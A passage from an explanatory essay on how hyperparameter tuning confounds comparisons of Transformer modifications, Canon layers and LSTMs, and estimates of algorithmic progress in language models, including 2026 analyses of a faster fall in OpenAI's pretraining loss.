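Most language models since then have been Transformers, which have no recurrent memory and instead use attention, in which each position draws on a weighted mix of the other positions it has access to. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed modifications in a model of about 223 million weights, with almost all hyperparameters fixed. Most gave no meaningful improvement. New activation functions were among the exceptions, and the best of them lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 nats. The mixture of softmaxes helped here too, lowering the loss to 1.821, but it made training over a third slower.

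Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with 19 newer modifications and 1.2 billion weights. Their baseline already included the activation function that had done best in 2021. They scored models by average accuracy on 12 tasks instead of perplexity. This choice mattered because one modification, sigmoid attention, had a validation loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but an accuracy 16 percentage points lower.

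With 19 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Two modifications met the stricter threshold. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 percentage points, and HybridNorm, which changes where each layer normalizes its signals, gained 0.7. At 3 billion weights, HybridNorm failed to train with any of three random seeds.

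That failure may be due to the recipe. Zhao and colleagues used the same optimizer settings for every model, and they note that HybridNorm might become stable with different settings. A shared recipe removes the advantage that a new design gets from extra tuning, but this one was developed for standard Transformers, so it can handicap a design that needs different settings. Narang and colleagues defended fixed settings by arguing that a truly useful change should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic." They also tried tuning one of the losing designs, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only 2 of 25 configurations helped, but the better one reduced the model's deficit from 0.22 nats to 0.08. It did so partly by using fewer repetitions and a slightly larger model, so the gain didn't come only from tuning.

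*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes the same problem in models with only 60,000 weights, most of them restricted to three weight values. Keeping the baseline's shape fixed reversed the ranking of architectures in one comparison, and leaving a learning rate untuned reversed the conclusion of another.

The architecture's share of a gain can still be large when both sides are tuned. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an AI agent improved a small language model by 0.030 bits per byte. Hyperparameter tuning alone achieved 19% of that improvement, and changes to the architecture added 81%. On text that encodes molecules, however, tuning alone did better than tuning and architecture changes together. Such percentages depend on how well tuned the starting model was.

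### Canon layers and the sensitivity of an experiment

Zhao and colleagues' strict test may have missed some real gains. They retrained seven other promising modifications at 3 billion weights, including two that had been within the noise at 1.2 billion, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The largest gain came from a combination that had gained only 0.3 points in the smaller model. All seven comparisons share a single baseline run, so an unlucky run would inflate every gain. But at 1.2 billion weights the baseline's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across seeds, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gains entirely.

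Canon layers are a clearer case of an experiment that was too insensitive. They give each position direct access to its neighbors by adding a learned weighted sum of the signals at the current and three preceding positions:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Canon layers add at most 0.15% to the number of weights in a Transformer. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested them in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a typical scale for academic work. With every model carefully tuned, most differences between architectures disappeared. Changing the random seed or the order of the data could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, more than Canon layers generally did.

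The sequel, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025), trained models of up to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Each Transformer was trained at its two best learning rates, with and without Canon layers, which gave eight matched pairs. The Canon model had the higher benchmark average in all eight. With 8 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, it reached a WikiText perplexity of 9.19, compared with 9.60 for the plain Transformer. That gain of 0.04 nats is nearly as large as the RHN's published lead over the tied LSTM, and this time the baseline had its own learning-rate search. The Canon model also needed about 28% fewer training tokens to match the plain Transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

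Canon layers were the same in both studies, so the earlier null result was not evidence that they didn't work. Allen-Zhu cannot tell whether the additional tokens or the better training text made the gain visible. The Canon models also applied the usual position encoding to only a quarter of each attention head, so the gain is the combined effect of the Canon layers and the reduced position encoding.

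The same experiments also compared gated linear attention with Gated DeltaNet. Both replace attention with a memory of fixed size, but Gated DeltaNet has a more elaborate rule for updating it. In versions that Allen-Zhu had improved and matched in size, Gated DeltaNet led on the benchmark average by up to 1.1 points. Once both had Canon layers, the difference was at most 0.3 points at every size. Much of the elaborate rule's apparent advantage may have come from mixing information between neighboring words, which the far simpler Canon layers can also do.

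## What tuning does to estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers also use published perplexities to estimate how fast AI algorithms improve, separately from growth in computing power. Whether unequal tuning distorts such an estimate depends on what the estimate is for. If it is meant to measure how much less compute the best known method needs each year, better tuning should count as progress, because a lab that knows better settings needs less compute. But gains from tuning should be left out of an estimate of how much a new architecture contributed, because the older network could have had better settings too.

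Both quantities are expressed as compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a given loss. If an old method needs 8 × 10^18 arithmetic operations to reach some loss and a new one needs 10^18, the gain is 8.

### A scaling law with a calendar in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the yearly gain from about 231 models that researchers had tested on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or the larger WikiText-103 between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of weights N and the amount of training text D, and added the publication date Y:

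$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

The first term is the error from limited model size, and the second is the error from limited data. Each shrinks by a fixed percentage per year even if N and D stay the same, and this rate measures algorithmic progress. The effect is the same as if models and datasets were growing. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so if effective model size and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

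Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold, though they concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more to the improvement in performance.

This formula has no variable for tuning effort, so it counts better tuning of later models as part of the yearly rate of progress. A drop in perplexity like the one from 69.0 to 58.3 on Penn Treebank, between the LSTMs of 2016 and 2017, raises the estimated rate. That is correct if the rate describes progress in the best known method, but it does not measure improvements in architecture alone.

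Even for the best known method, tuning complicates the estimate in two ways. First, the formula counts the compute for one training run, but Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune their best LSTM, and a factor of 1,500 equals seven years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. Adding all of that compute to every later model would overstate what the model needed, since others can reuse the settings, but leaving it out ignores the work of finding them. Second, further searching brings little once researchers have tuned a network well, so a trend that includes a period of catching up on tuning may be too steep to extrapolate.

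Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the Transformer at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This estimate is more sensitive to unequal tuning than the overall rate is. If the older recurrent networks in the data were poorly tuned, tuning explains part of the 7.2-fold gain. But Transformers trained on such small corpora may have been badly regularized, which would make the estimate too low.

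Published perplexities are inconsistent in other ways, such as how researchers split the text into tokens, how many passes they make through the data and how much context they give the model. Ho and colleagues varied their treatment of these choices and found broadly the same results. This handles random inconsistencies well, which mostly widen the confidence interval. It doesn't address tuning that improved steadily over the years, because such a trend looks the same as algorithmic progress.

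Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised the related problem that some methods are better than their date would predict, and their quality may be correlated with how much compute their developers used. A rich lab can afford both a larger model and a longer hyperparameter search. The regression would then credit some of the lab's skill to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress would be too low. If labs with better methods used less compute, the estimate would be too high. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write that the correction could lower estimated progress by a factor of ten, but its direction is uncertain unless we know which pattern dominates.

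### What one learning rate is worth

Experiments can measure the effect of tuning directly in compute. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its weights. Tuning only the learning rate of a baseline with 100 million weights made training up to twice as fast. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one, but against well-tuned baselines the speedup fell to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion weights.

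At Ho and colleagues' rate, a 2-fold gain equals eight months of progress and a 1.1-fold gain about one month. So a comparison in which only the new method had a well-chosen learning rate could show eight months of progress where there was none.

### The Transformer against an LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues trained the old and new architectures themselves to avoid relying on mixed published results. They built the LSTM using Melis and colleagues' recipe, which makes it a much stronger baseline than most LSTMs of its time. They trained all the models, which had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, on the same web text. For each architecture, they used short runs to test eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, then fitted a curve that gave the best learning rate for any size.

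The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale:

| Point of comparison | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 nats | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 nats | 29 |
| Typical compute of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 |

The Transformer in the table also has later refinements, such as a newer activation function and a newer way of encoding word positions, but these matter less. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of them together, the curve kept nearly the same slope. The gains also overlapped, as they did in the AWD-LSTM ablations. Multiplying the separate effects predicts a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

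The advantage grows because the two architectures follow different power laws. Gundlach and colleagues set the loss that no model can avoid at 1.9 nats and fitted the rest as

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

where C is training compute in arithmetic operations. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

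$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4, so no single number describes that advantage, and a test on small models will make it look modest. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs in speech models, which makes it less likely that the difference is peculiar to this experiment.

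### From 77-fold to 3,360-fold

The curves, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 (about 1.3 × 10^22 operations), give a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and training text for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6.

The 3.7-fold gain is a large-scale tuning gain. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the earlier advice partly to experiments on models that were too small and to the use of the same warmup period (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) for every model size. The correction did not change the network's architecture, so the whole gain counts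 as progress in the best known method rather than in architecture.

Gundlach and colleagues say their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. However, they date the 22,000-fold figure to 2012–2023, and halving every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000-fold. Over equal periods, the shortfall is closer to 28-fold. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the gap.

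The choice of baseline affects the estimated rate of progress as well as the total. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same scale is a constant 2-fold, which gives a growth rate of zero. Extending the 63% rate into the future therefore predicts how far LSTMs would fall behind at a scale where hardly anyone would train one.

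In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of models and training text by combining published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations. Newer data brought a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency. Newer recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain, which means they halved the compute needed about every three years. The recipes included hyperparameters, so not all of the 3.7-fold gain came from architecture. Patel and Han measured performance on ten easy benchmarks, since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. They also point out that much work on models aims to keep very large training runs stable, and small experiments can't show the value of that work.

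### How well tuned was this LSTM?

Dropout, which made large LSTMs possible on Penn Treebank, was harmful in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. With the learning rate tuned for both, a small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 nats with Melis and colleagues' dropout settings and 5.9 without dropout. Dropout hurt because these models had little opportunity to memorize their training text. They had about 40 tokens for every weight, while the large LSTM of 2014 had 71 weights for every word of Penn Treebank. On the LSTM curve, which was fitted to larger runs, a difference of 0.6 nats at this level corresponds to about an eightfold difference in compute. If Gundlach and colleagues had kept the dropout of the 2017 recipe, they might have doubled or tripled the measured gap between architectures at larger scales, or increased it even more, without changing either architecture.

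They caught that problem, but most of the other LSTM settings came from Melis and colleagues, who had tuned for much smaller corpora. Those settings included the weight decay and the number of tokens, 32, over which training carries the error signal back. The Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of a sequence at once. Melis and colleagues' experiment on WikiText-2 had shown how much borrowed settings can hurt an LSTM's performance.

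Small errors of this kind matter because the extrapolation is so long. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the LSTM's loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they also varied the losses within the range they had measured, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

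The low end of the narrower range requires only a slightly better LSTM. By the fitted curves, its loss would have to be about 0.04 nats lower at 10^17 operations, near the largest LSTM trained, and unchanged at 10^16. This reduction is smaller than the RHN's published lead over the tied LSTM in 2016, which vanished when both were tuned. But the improvement would have to appear at the larger size and continue to grow, and it is unclear whether better tuning would achieve that.

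Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that "golden" hyperparameters could shrink the gap or change the scaling relationship. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Their Transformer exponent agrees with a careful independent study, but their LSTM exponent hasn't been checked in this way. The Transformer's measured advantage at small scale is the firmest part of the result. That advantage probably grows with compute, but the 3,360-fold total is a rough estimate.

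### The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Leading labs have recently begun to use loss as a public measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. A base model is one that has been pretrained on text but has not gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

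Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two connected straight lines, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Because the earlier rate is so small, a slight change in it changes the ratio considerably. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

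The size of the change is somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small and that the figures may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer split the same code into fewer, longer tokens, the loss per token would rise even for an equally good model. Progress before 2026 would then look slower than it was, and the acceleration would look larger.

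Even a perfectly measured curve of loss against date can't show what caused the fall. Ho and colleagues' regression at least included the size of each model and of its training set. Without those, the effects of more compute, better data, a new architecture and better tuning can't be distinguished. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. That would explain the fall without a sudden jump in the pace of research. The flat stretch in the data fits this account, since Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The account is still a conjecture based on public information.

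Anthropic's data support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR saw a less distinct acceleration in that curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. Kaplan also stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains in capability. Two broad capability indexes, from METR and the research group Epoch, show no break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

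To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, OpenAI would need to train a model with its 2025 recipe on 2026 levels of compute, retuning the hyperparameters for the larger size, and compare its loss with that of the new models. To separate the effect of architecture from that of other algorithmic improvements, it would also need to train the old architecture with the new training recipe.
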